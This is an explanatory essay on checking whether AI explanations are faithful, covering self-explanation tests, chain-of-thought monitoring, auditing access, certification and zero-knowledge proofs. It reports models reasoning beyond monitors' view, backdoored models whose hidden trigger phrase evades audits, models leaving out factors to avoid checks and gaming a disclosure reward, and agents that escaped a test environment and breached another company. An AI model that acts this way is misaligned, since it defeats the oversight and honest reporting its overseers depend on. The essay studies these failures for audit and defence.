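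The examiner can also start from the explanation. If it attributes a refusal to two job changes, she can replace them with a steady job history and run the model again. If the model now recommends approval, the job changes mattered. If it still recommends refusal, the explanation may be false, or the applicant's debts alone may have been enough for a refusal.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran tests like this on the common office task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one customer in two databases. They used three language models, ten datasets and several wordings of the request. Three of the datasets were new and synthetic, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each model had to score how much each part of the records contributed to its decision and propose changes that would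 reverse that decision. The researchers could then make those changes and see whether the decision changed.

The explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the scores agreed poorly with the changes the same model proposed to reverse its decision. A model might name the date of birth as decisive but propose changing only the address. Explanation methods that repeatedly alter the records and observe the effects were significantly more trustworthy, but far more expensive to run on a language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called Ellmer, which treats the model's own explanation, though unreliable, as a guess about what to check, then tests it. Ellmer's explanations were about as good as those from the expensive methods and cost up to ten times less.

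When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can also test the reasoning by changing it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut out parts of the reasoning or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the altered text. But a changed answer is weaker evidence than it seems. Haiku had worked its reasoning out backwards, yet if someone had replaced its 0.8 with 0.6, it might well have answered 3, and the reasoning would have passed the test.

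### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Ordinary training does not reward faithful explanations, so Cheah and colleagues tried to reward them directly. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. To each question they added either a random word, such as "secretly", or someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They balanced the data so that half of these insertions changed the model's answer.

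They first trained the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this for the kind of insertion used in training. But when asked to explain an answer, they still failed to mention insertions they could identify as influential.

The second method used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no effect. Phi-CCT rose sharply on questions like those in training, but not always on other datasets:

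| Model | Insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama | Opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | Opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

With balanced data and evenly split errors, a score of 0.66 means that the model correctly mentioned or left out the insertion in 83% of cases. A score of 0.25 corresponds to 62%, and 0.07 to 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Only Qwen's training on opinions carried over fully to new datasets. The opinions came from a short list of templates ("My friend says …", "Many people believe …"), so they may be easier to recognise than arbitrary words.

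Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The clearest gain was Llama's score of 0.18, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which kind Llama was trained on. A bank would need much broader transfer, because it can't list in advance everything that might influence its model.

The reward also has a loophole. In one example, a character called Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option changed the answer from giving organised directions to making sure that they were accurate. One of the trained models explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word, even though it does not identify the word as the reason for the change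 and contradicts the model's answer.

Cheah and colleagues checked whether simpler strategies could explain the improvement. The trained models did not copy more of the question into their explanations, but they did write shorter ones, particularly when they mentioned no insertion. The researchers also acknowledge that they identified the influential insertions from each model's behaviour before training. The models' decisions may have changed since then, and some of the improvement could reflect that change rather than better disclosure.

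*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a newer approach for reasoning written before the answer. Training rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output, meaning that reading the reasoning helps someone predict the output. This requires no planted hints or labels. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, for example because earlier training had compressed it. However, reasoning can be informative about an answer without being faithful, as with Haiku, whose 0.8 would have let any reader predict the 4.

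### Reasoning that stays off the page

People who monitor AI systems often don't need a model's stated reasoning to be fully faithful. If a model writes "I will delete the log so that nobody notices", a monitor can act on it without knowing what else influenced the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Monitoring the reasoning works best when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps, because at least some of its reasoning must then appear in the text.

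Two recent findings suggest that models need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their initial training makes them better at predicting text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives its figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models.

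A loan recommendation probably takes less work than a 40-minute competition problem. A model that can do all the work for a recommendation internally may still write several paragraphs of reasoning, but it doesn't need them to reach that recommendation.

One response is to compare the text with the model's internals. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual pieces of reasoning. Tracing every token would take too much computation, so the program selects a few informative tokens in each sentence and builds a small attribution graph around them. It then makes two maps of how the sentences relate to each other, one from these graphs and one from the model's average internal state while it processes each sentence. The more the two maps differ, the more likely the program is to classify the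 reasoning as unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues' program outperformed earlier detectors, which mostly judge the text alone, on four datasets. They argue that such detectors confuse faithful reasoning with correct reasoning, since a model can write a flawless derivation that played no part in its answer. But the datasets they used label each example as faithful or unfaithful from observable signs, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons. A high score therefore means that the program matches those labels, and it could reproduce their errors.

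### When a language model explains an ensemble

A language model can also explain another model's decision. A bank might compute feature scores for its ensemble and have a language model turn them into a letter. This should be easier to check than a language model's explanation of its own decision, because an examiner can compare the letter with the scores.

Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, using a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Four boosted ensembles and a neural network each estimate the risk of default, and a second, smaller network combines their estimates. To explain a decision, the system averages the results of two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's responses.

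The system passes the four highest-scoring factors, with their signs, to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt also contains the applicant's details, some general information about which features matter most, and an instruction to describe in two or three sentences how the factors change the risk. Phi-2 always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same text.

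Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that a program can run on the result:

- Every factor in the text must be among those supplied.
- The text must give each factor the right direction, raising or lowering the risk.
- The text must mention the factor with the largest score.

They applied these checks to a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The ensemble put the risk of default at 94%. Phi-2's explanation was fluent and failed all three:

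| Factor | Combined score | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The letter left out the obvious problem, a loan as large as the applicant's annual income. It also reversed three of the four directions it gave, and age was not among the four factors supplied. An applicant who believed the letter might conclude that a lower income would have helped.

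Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model's general beliefs about credit overrode the scores. That could explain the venture purpose, which sounds risky. It doesn't explain the income, because a high income lowers risk according to both common sense and the score. Perhaps Phi-2 wrote as though every factor raised the risk because its input described the overall risk as high.

This is one text by one small model, and Pratama and Tseng stress that it doesn't show how often such failures occur. A larger model might do much better. But the case does show that careful instructions and a fixed output don't guarantee accuracy. Pratama and Tseng recommend running the three checks on every text and sending a standard template whenever a check fails.

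A text that passed would agree with the scores, but the scores might still misrepresent the ensemble. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature came eleventh under SHAP. The four factors in Phi-2's prompt accounted for 72% of the total attribution on average, so the prompt left out more than a quarter of it.

Past defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen features in the ensemble, because the lender's own loan grade already reflects them. A letter that correctly followed the scores would therefore omit an applicant's past defaults, even if they caused her poor grade.

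Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, had more success with estimates about students. Instead of relying on instructions, they fine-tuned a language model with about two billion parameters on worked examples. Each example starts from a decomposition of a machine-learning model's estimate for one student. For instance, a 0.31 probability of going to college might break down as

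0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01

where 0.23 is the average for all students, 0.09 comes from strong results in mathematics, −0.02 comes from low family income, and 0.01 is a remainder that the listed factors do not explain. Pan and colleagues chose a method that leaves a remainder because SHAP scores must add up exactly, so they never report anything as unexplained.

An audit compares every text with the decomposition behind it to check that the arithmetic adds up, that the text represents the contributions correctly and includes the remainder, and that the recommendation fits the estimate. In the main application, which used American survey data on how advanced mathematics courses affect college enrolment, 98.8% of the texts passed and none contained an invented figure.

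The researchers also ran simulations with known true effects. When the examples contained the true effects, the language model reproduced them closely and cited no irrelevant factors. When the examples came from a realistic machine-learning model, the estimates were less accurate, and nearly all the error came from the machine-learning model. The texts were equally fluent in both cases. Auditing the text against the decomposition can't detect this error, because a wrong estimate can still have a consistent decomposition.

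Once trained, the language model in this system also makes the estimates, so a school can run it on a laptop without the original model. Its explanation still follows the original model's decomposition, but it may reach its estimate in a very different way. The language model is a surrogate, and the audit checks its text against the original model's reasons.

### What an examiner can check

Suppose the bank's language model writes, "I recommend refusal mainly because the applicant changed jobs twice in a year. Her nationality played no part." An examiner can check the job changes against the application. If the applicant changed jobs only once, the statement is wrong, whatever happened inside the model.

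She can also test whether the recommendation depended on the job changes by removing them and running the model again. The word "mainly" is harder to test. She could compare the effect of removing the job changes with that of halving the debts, but the result would depend on how large a change she chose for each. She can test the claim about nationality by changing that detail in the application. A reproducible reversal would disprove the claim, but the lack of one would not prove it, because another detail, such as the applicant's place of birth, could have been enough by itself to produce the same recommendation.

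If a language model wrote the statement to describe an ensemble, she can use a program to check every factor, figure and direction in it against the scores. She would then have to examine the scores themselves, using the methods available for ensembles.

Rerunning the model cannot show her how it got from the job changes to the refusal. It might have treated them as a sign of unstable income, or it might have learned that applications with several employers usually end in refusal. If both routes lead to the same recommendation on every application she tries, her tests cannot distinguish them, just as checking Haiku's sums cannot show how it added. The model's own description is no evidence of which route it took.

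## What an outside auditor can verify

The examiner in the last example could rerun the bank's language model on any application, and in earlier tests she could also switch off parts of it. Many outside auditors can do neither, and what they can verify depends on what the developer lets them see.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines levels of access by what an investigator can obtain. White-box access means the model's weights, its training data and the developer's training records. Grey-box access means the logs, prompts and settings of the system in use, without the weights. A bank that runs another firm's language model in its own software typically has grey-box access. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only, which is usually all a regulator has at the start of an investigation.

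According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced systems, and developers decide whether to grant even that. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more restrictive, although some publish their models' weights.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a recent incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the investigation, with six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

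An auditor with black-box access may also receive explanations. She can learn more about the model from these than from its outputs, but the party she is auditing provides them.

### Outputs alone

An auditor who can choose her own inputs can test many claims about input features. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every possible input must share the property. Sensitivity to nationality is testable, but the claim that six particular attention heads pass on information about the applicant's employer is not, because two models can compute the same outputs in different ways.

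The simplest way to test whether nationality affects decisions is to take random applications, change only the nationality and compare the decisions. If the change reverses the decision for 1% of applications, 300 pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one reversal. If it does so for one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for the same chance. Finding no reversal in 300 pairs suggests only that reversals are rare.

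Auditing a model through queries assumes that the answers come from the same model that makes decisions about real customers. Yadav and colleagues point out that queries alone can't confirm this, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's queries.

Certifiers often work with a fixed set of test cases instead of choosing inputs. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that no statistic computed from a model's predictions on such data can rule out a certain kind of failure. Their proof uses two models that differ only in their weight on an input that never varies in the test data. For example, two lenders might score applicants as follows, with income and debt in standard units:

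- Model A: 2 × income − 1.5 × debt
- Model B: 2 × income − 1.5 × debt − 8 × new region

"New region" is 1 for applicants from a region where the lender has not yet opened, and 0 for everyone else. Every applicant in the test data has a 0, so the models give them identical scores. The models' accuracy and calibration (whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time) are therefore identical too. But when the lender opens in the new region, model B will reject almost every applicant from there.

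Shakhovska and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 12 features. The two models' predictions matched exactly on the test data, where one input was constant. A measure of how similarly their scores respond to each feature, which is 1 for a perfect match, was below 0.19. When the constant input began to vary, one model was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The result also holds approximately if the input varies slightly in the test data, because the test statistics then differ only slightly.

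The explanation in this theorem is the model's sensitivity to each input, which for a linear model means its weights. Other explanations could miss the difference between the models. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is 0 for anyone with the average value of that feature. Every applicant in the test data has the average value for the new region, so a certifier who collected Shapley values for all of them would get the same results from both models.

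An auditor with black-box access to model B could find the fault with a single query if she thought of setting "new region" to 1. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough to certify a model against this type of failure before deployment, but their theorem covers only what an auditor can learn from data like the test set. An auditor who chooses her own inputs can learn more. She can vary 12 features one at a time, but she can't try every rare phrase that might make a language model fail.

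### A language model with a hidden fault

Shakhovska and colleagues also tried their approach on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, which they adapted to predict whether posts from war-reporting channels on Telegram would be widely forwarded. To explain its predictions, they scored how much each token contributed and combined the scores into a profile of the words the model relied on. Their certificate requires this profile to drift no more than 0.20 from a reference profile, where 0 means no change.

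The language model's drift was at or above the limit for every amount of training data tested, and it varied widely between runs. Staying below the limit was a modest requirement, since an attribution profile can be stable without being faithful. Shakhovska and colleagues treat these measurements as mainly descriptive, because such profiles are noisy when data are limited.

The check on predictions was conformal coverage, which measures how often the model's set of possible answers includes the right one. The target was 90%, and anything above 88% passed. The model narrowly passed on posts from the month it was trained on, at 88.6%, but coverage fell to 81.1% on posts from five months later.

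They then trained versions of the model with a hidden fault that let a rare phrase switch the prediction. On ordinary posts, coverage stayed at a normal 88% to 90%, even though the phrase switched the prediction at least 99% of the time in the most affected versions. The explanation audit also missed the fault, because it used ordinary posts that did not contain the phrase. The experiment, with one run per version, therefore confirms that prediction statistics can miss a fault like this, but it does not show that explanations would reveal it.

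Explanations did somewhat better with a simple linear model of the same posts. As the researchers made the fault stronger, the drift in the model's profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, while its accuracy on matching data improved. But 0.18 is within the limit of 0.20, so the faulty model would have passed. A sound model trained on only 1,200 posts had a drift of 0.24 and would have failed.

The theorem proves that misleading pairs of models exist, but not that they are common. It gives a certifier of a real system reason to check which inputs never varied in the test data, and to vary those inputs or inspect their weights.

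### When explanations save work

Truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose she knows that a lender's model is linear, and the lender shows her the application most similar to a refused one that the model would approve. The smallest change that leads to approval changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the weights are 3 for income, −4 for debt and 0 for nationality, the nearest approved application might have 0.3 more income, 0.4 less debt and the same nationality. Yadav and colleagues prove that this one answer is enough to tell whether the model uses nationality for any applicant.

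They also tested single decision trees, where the explanation was the path an application took through the tree. For a 1,030-node tree trained on credit data, their method needed an average of 54 queries to find that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

These savings depend on trusting the provider. Suppose a lender's explanation is an Anchors-style rule, such as "the model refuses 98% of applicants who match these conditions." Under the general bound in *XAudit*, an auditor needs about 18,400 matching applications to confirm that percentage to within one point with 95% confidence. A calculation tailored to rates near 98% reduces this to about 750, which is still more than the 300 pairs that would probably reveal a 1% sensitivity to nationality without any explanations. *XAudit* therefore recommends auditing without such explanations if the provider is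 likely to be untruthful.

### How much data it takes to check an explanation

Applicants who want to check a lender's explanations may have to rely on the letters they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor in this position, who sees a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and the explanation for it, but can't submit new cases.

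Here, a local explanation is a region around an applicant plus a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. A refusal letter might read, "We refuse everyone whose income is within €2,000 of yours and whose debts are within €1,000 of yours." The region is the range of incomes and debts, and the rule is "refuse". Anchors gives explanations of this form for numerical data. LIME and gradient-based methods also roughly fit the definition, with a weighted sum as the rule.

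The explanation's local error is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree:

local error = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R ]

Here f is the model, g is the rule, R is the region and x′ is a random case. If 200 of the pooled cases fall in the region and the lender approved 30 of them, the estimated local error is 15%. The auditor chooses the largest local error γ that she will tolerate, then estimates the share of all explanations whose local error exceeds it.

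The size of the regions affects how useful an explanation is and how hard it is to check. A region that contains only the applicant has no error but tells her nothing new, while a region that contains everyone would require a simple rule to replace the whole model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define an explainer's locality, λ, as the share of the data in its smallest region. If a region holds one case in 1,000, an auditor has to draw an average of 1,000 random cases to find one in it, and needs several to estimate an error rate.

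Their lower bound makes this precise. For any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases is roughly in proportion to 1/λ or higher. They also give a method that works with a number of cases of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the relative leeway the auditor allows around γ, and ε₂ is the error she accepts in the estimated share. The method splits the cases into two groups and uses one to test the explanations given to the other. Because λ is in the denominator here too, small regions are the main obstacle.

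Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use hypothetical data on three concentric spheres to show how small regions can get. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the inner and outer ones. No flat boundary can separate these curved layers over a large area. For a case on the outer sphere, they prove that any explanation with a ball-shaped region and a linear rule either has a local error of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features.

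| Features | Largest share of the data the region can hold | Average draws before one lands in it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 19,683 |
| 14 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The proven minimum number of cases is smaller than the last column suggests, because the lower bound has small constants. For a locality of one in 1.2 billion and tolerances of 1%, a reliable audit needs at least about 84,000 cases, which is still more letters than most groups of applicants could collect.

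Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, but their lower bound has limits. It describes the worst case, so a particular lender's explanations may be easier to check. It assumes continuous data, where at least one feature never takes exactly the same value twice. It also doesn't cover Shapley scores, which don't specify a region or a rule.

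Explanations of tabular data can have much larger regions. For the Australian credit data, a solver found sufficient reasons that each covered 9% of records on average, so about one random record in eleven would fall in a typical region. The smallest region, which determines the locality, may be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors auditable on tabular data with few features, but they expect much smaller regions for images.

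The auditor in their framework also can't choose her inputs. If she could, she would create applications inside the region and run the model on them, and the region's size would no longer matter. With about 900 such applications, she could estimate an error rate near 10% with a standard error of one percentage point. The applications would have to be realistic, though, because local error is defined over the cases that occur in practice.

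Passing an audit for local error doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call low local error necessary but not sufficient for trust, since an explanation that matches the model's decisions near a given input could still mislead in other ways.

### How the choice of checks affects the answers

If a language model lists the factors that influenced its recommendation, an auditor can test each one by replacing it several times and counting how often the recommendation changes. Each replacement requires another run, so she may not be able to check every factor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that concentrating on the factors the model rates as important, though it seems sensible, rewards the model for leaving factors out.

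In one setup, the model rates each factor from 0 to 1, and the correct rating is the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. For each factor the auditor checks, the penalty is the squared difference between the rating and the share of replacements that changed the answer. If the auditor chose factors without regard to the ratings, an honest report would have the lowest expected penalty.

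Suppose every factor in a loan application changes the recommendation half the time, so the honest rating is always 0.5. With three replacements, the auditor will observe a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An honest rating therefore receives an average penalty of 0.083 per check from noise alone, while a rating of 0 receives 0.333. But if the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, a model that rates everything 0 is never checked, so it receives no penalty.

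| How the auditor allocates one check | Expected penalty, honest report | Expected penalty, every factor rated 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% at random, the rest by rating | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 25% at random, the rest by rating | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is the mixed rule in the last two rows, which reserves part of the budget for checks that do not depend on the report, without increasing the total number of checks. They used data from 4,000 test cases to simulate an agent that always maximises its score. When checks followed the ratings, the agent rated 37% of the factors 0 to avoid scrutiny. With 10% of the budget reserved, about 98% of its ratings were truthful.

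In the loan example, an auditor would need to reserve more than 25%, rather than 10%. This is a hard case because the noise is greatest when a factor matters half the time. Using more replacements per factor would also help. With ten instead of three, an honest rating loses only 0.025 per check, and reserving 10% is just enough to make rating honestly better than staying silent.

Rewarding the model for each factor it mentions doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues show that such a bonus encourages it to exaggerate factors that had no effect. In their simulation, the agent's best rating for an irrelevant factor was about 0.39.

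The researchers also tested five commercial language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the researchers listed the possible reports with the expected reward for each, the models overwhelmingly chose to leave everything out if checks followed the ratings, and to be truthful if checks didn't. The models followed the incentive much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule. The greater danger may therefore be a developer who trains a model to score well on such audits, rather than the model's own strategy.

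Some omissions occurred without any such incentive. On questions about social bias, the models often understated how much race, gender or other aspects of identity had affected their answers. An auditor who checked only the factors the models rated highly would probably have missed this.

### What full access adds

An auditor with full access can run a solver on a forest or suppress features in a language model instead of relying on letters and ratings. She still has to choose a method, and analysts with full access to the same small model have reached conflicting conclusions about it.

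How much access helps depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a target model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. They used three tasks:

- **Measuring fairness:** To estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access to the model's internals.
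- **Detecting altered responses:** To tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response, access was decisive, and the model's early layers helped most.
- **Detecting lies by language models:** Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer that the auditor could see. More access did not always help with types of lies absent from the auditor's training, but a larger auditing network did.

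The models in the first two tasks were small classifiers built for the experiment, while the lie detectors worked on language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The results are lower bounds, because a better auditing method might do more with the same access. None of the tasks involved checking whether an explanation is faithful. The closest evidence that Goyal and colleagues cite is an earlier exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only black-box access did not.

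### Proofs that keep the model secret

Developers often refuse to give auditors access to their models, to protect trade secrets. Cryptography can partly get around this, and *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to explanations using two tools. The first is a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that the bank publishes in advance. It doesn't reveal the weights, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

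When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. LIME depends on random variations of the application, so the bank and the customer each supply a random number so that neither can control the variations. The proof confirms that the bank generated the variations correctly, ran the model on them and fitted the weighted sum. To save work, it only checks that the fitted sum is close enough to the best possible one, rather than repeating the fitting.

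For small neural networks, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for the nearest case with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes. At a minute and a half each, proofs for 10,000 decisions would take the researchers' 64-processor server about 250 hours. That might be acceptable for a small lender, but the networks had only two layers of 16 neurons, and the forests in the same study had only five or six trees.

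A valid proof shows that the bank ran the agreed procedure on the committed model, not that the procedure gives faithful explanations. For example, LIME and SHAP ranked the features differently in the loan system with Phi-2, and a bank could in principle attach a valid proof to either ranking. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not prevent every way of doing so.

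One suggestion is to add a proof of how the developer trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost ensembles. The proof shows that a committed ensemble is the result of running the stated training procedure on a committed dataset. The auditor learns nothing else about the data, so she can't tell from the proof whether they were representative or contained errors.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the idea to language models. Its proof prevents a developer from substituting other weights, changing the declared architecture or overstating how well the model performs on a public set of texts. But it reveals nothing else about the weights or the model's internal activity, so an auditor can't use it to learn what a particular attention head does.

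In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) regard zero-knowledge proofs as evidence about well-defined computations, and an auditor must still compare that evidence with the legal requirements. They consider full proofs most suitable for audits on demand and discuss less demanding options for other situations. A bank could generate proofs for only a random sample of its decisions, run the model on trusted hardware, or divide the computation among several parties that do not collude.

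A bank could also use these methods to prove simpler claims than a LIME explanation. *ExpProof* cites a classic result that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement in NP, the class with quickly checkable proofs. The claim "With €200 more income a month, the committed model would have approved you" is easy to prove because the proof only has to cover one more run of the model. "Your debts guarantee a refusal, whatever the rest of your application says" is harder. For an ordinary forest, the bank could start from a solver's log, but it would have to show in zero knowledge that every step in the log is valid.

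## What a certificate about an explanation can say

A bank can use a solver's log to prove that certain debts guarantee a refusal. If it attaches a zero-knowledge proof to a LIME explanation, it can prove only that it ran LIME as agreed. An auditor who finds that a rule matches the model in 98% of sampled cases has only estimated how often the rule matches it overall. A bank could call any of these explanations "certified", so a certifier needs to say whether an explanation is logically guaranteed, passed a specified statistical test, or came from a specified procedure.

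| What the certifier asserts | Evidence for a tree ensemble | Evidence for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is guaranteed | A solver's log that a second program has checked | Reruns of every case the claim covers, if there are few enough |
| It passed a stated test | A rule's error rate on a random sample of applications | How often changing the stated reason changes the recommendation |
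| It came from a stated procedure | Feature scores that a second examiner can recompute | A circuit or attribution graph that a second examiner can reproduce |

Solvers can't handle a large language model, but some claims cover so few inputs that an examiner can run the model on all of them. Suppose the bank's model always picks its most likely token, its software gives the same output every time, and the application form offers 200 nationalities. Then 199 extra runs settle whether a different nationality alone would have changed the recommendation on one application. If the form also offers 200 countries of birth, checking every combination of the two takes 40,000 runs in total. An examiner can't check a free-text field this way, because its possible entries can't all be listed.

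A certificate about a procedure is the weakest of these. An examiner who recomputes a lender's feature scores will catch any that the lender invented or altered, but she will not learn whether another reasonable procedure would have ranked a different feature first. Mahale's filing rule partly addresses this by requiring most defensible analyses to agree.

### Two specimen certificates

For a refusal by a random forest, a certifier could sign a guarantee. The details here are invented:

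> This certificate covers application 1187 and loan forest 4.2 (file fingerprint on record), a model that decides by majority vote of 100 trees. With total debt of €41,000 and five open accounts, the model refuses the application without exception, whatever the values of the other 18 features within the ranges in Annex A. Neither feature guarantees the refusal alone, and other sets of features may also guarantee it. A SAT solver proved this using the thresholds stored in the model file, and a separate program checked the solver's log. The certificate is void if the bank retrains the model, changes how it counts votes or calculates a feature, or accepts values outside Annex A.

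For the language model, a test result is more realistic:

> This certificate covers loan writer 2.1 (weights and instructions on record), set to always pick the most likely token, on applications in English for personal loans up to €50,000 received from January to June 2026. The examiner drew 400 refusals at random, replaced the fact given as the main reason in the model's text with the standard value in Annex B, and ran the model again. The recommendation changed to approval in 352 cases (88%). When the examiner instead replaced a random fact that the text did not mention, it changed in 36 (9%). The first rate must exceed 80%; with 95% confidence, it is above 84%. The certificate does not cover the model's internal computation or any single refusal. It is void after 31 December 2026, or earlier if the weights, instructions or settings change or the bank starts to receive different kinds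 of applications.

The comparison with unmentioned facts is needed because, if replacing almost any fact reversed the recommendation, 88% would be no evidence that the model had named the right one. In the 48 failures, the stated reason was not necessarily false, since another fact in the file may have been enough for a refusal by itself.

Retraining voids both certificates, but a change in the bank's customers voids only the second. The solver checked every combination of values in the annex, however rare, while the 88% figure covers only the people who applied in those six months. The second certificate is also easier to void by accident. If the bank rents its model and the supplier updates it without notice, the bank's staff may not realise that the certificate has lapsed.

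### Certifying reasons as well as predictions

Shakhovska and colleagues want certifiers to examine explanations as well as predictions. Their theorem about models with identical test results is a strong argument for this. A refused applicant also can't learn from an accuracy certificate what to contest.

The difficulty is finding a measure of explanations that detects hidden faults. The limit on drift failed to do this in the paper's own experiments. Neither example certificate would reliably detect a rare phrase that switches the language model's recommendation. The theorem is a good reason to test more kinds of input, but it does not make any particular explanation trustworthy.

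### Certifying behaviour only

A certifier could instead test what a model does without claiming to explain why it does it. Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, compares this to aviation. Engineers cannot model exactly how lift works, but they can specify the conditions in which an aircraft may fly and test it under those conditions, and air travel has become very safe.

*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed scheme in which a certification authority chooses a property, such as robustness, and draws up a map of checks. The map can cover the model's original training, its adaptation to a task, its answers, and whatever the application produces from them. An accredited laboratory carries out the checks, and each result determines which check comes next.

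For example, the laboratory might ask a model to write the set-up file for an online service that must stay available. If the file creates several copies of the service, the laboratory next checks whether traffic can reach them. If it uses an automatic load balancer, the laboratory checks the balancer's limits instead. Either design can be robust. The authority awards a certificate if at least one complete route through the map succeeds, and the certificate includes the map and the evidence.

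When a developer keeps the original training secret, the scheme leaves that part out or relies on the available documents. Bena and colleagues plan to investigate evidence from mechanistic interpretability. For now, a certificate under the scheme need not contain any claim about the model's internal reasons.

The scheme was tried on an application that checks the security of cloud systems. One module uses a language model to explain technical results to non-experts, and the test measured whether its explanations were readable. The laboratory collected 20 results, asked for five explanations of each, and applied two standard formulas, one based on the length of words and sentences and the other on the share of unfamiliar words. A result passed if at least one of its five explanations was readable. The module still failed because its explanations used too many unfamiliar words (average scores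 of 11.4 to 12.2, against a limit of 8.99).

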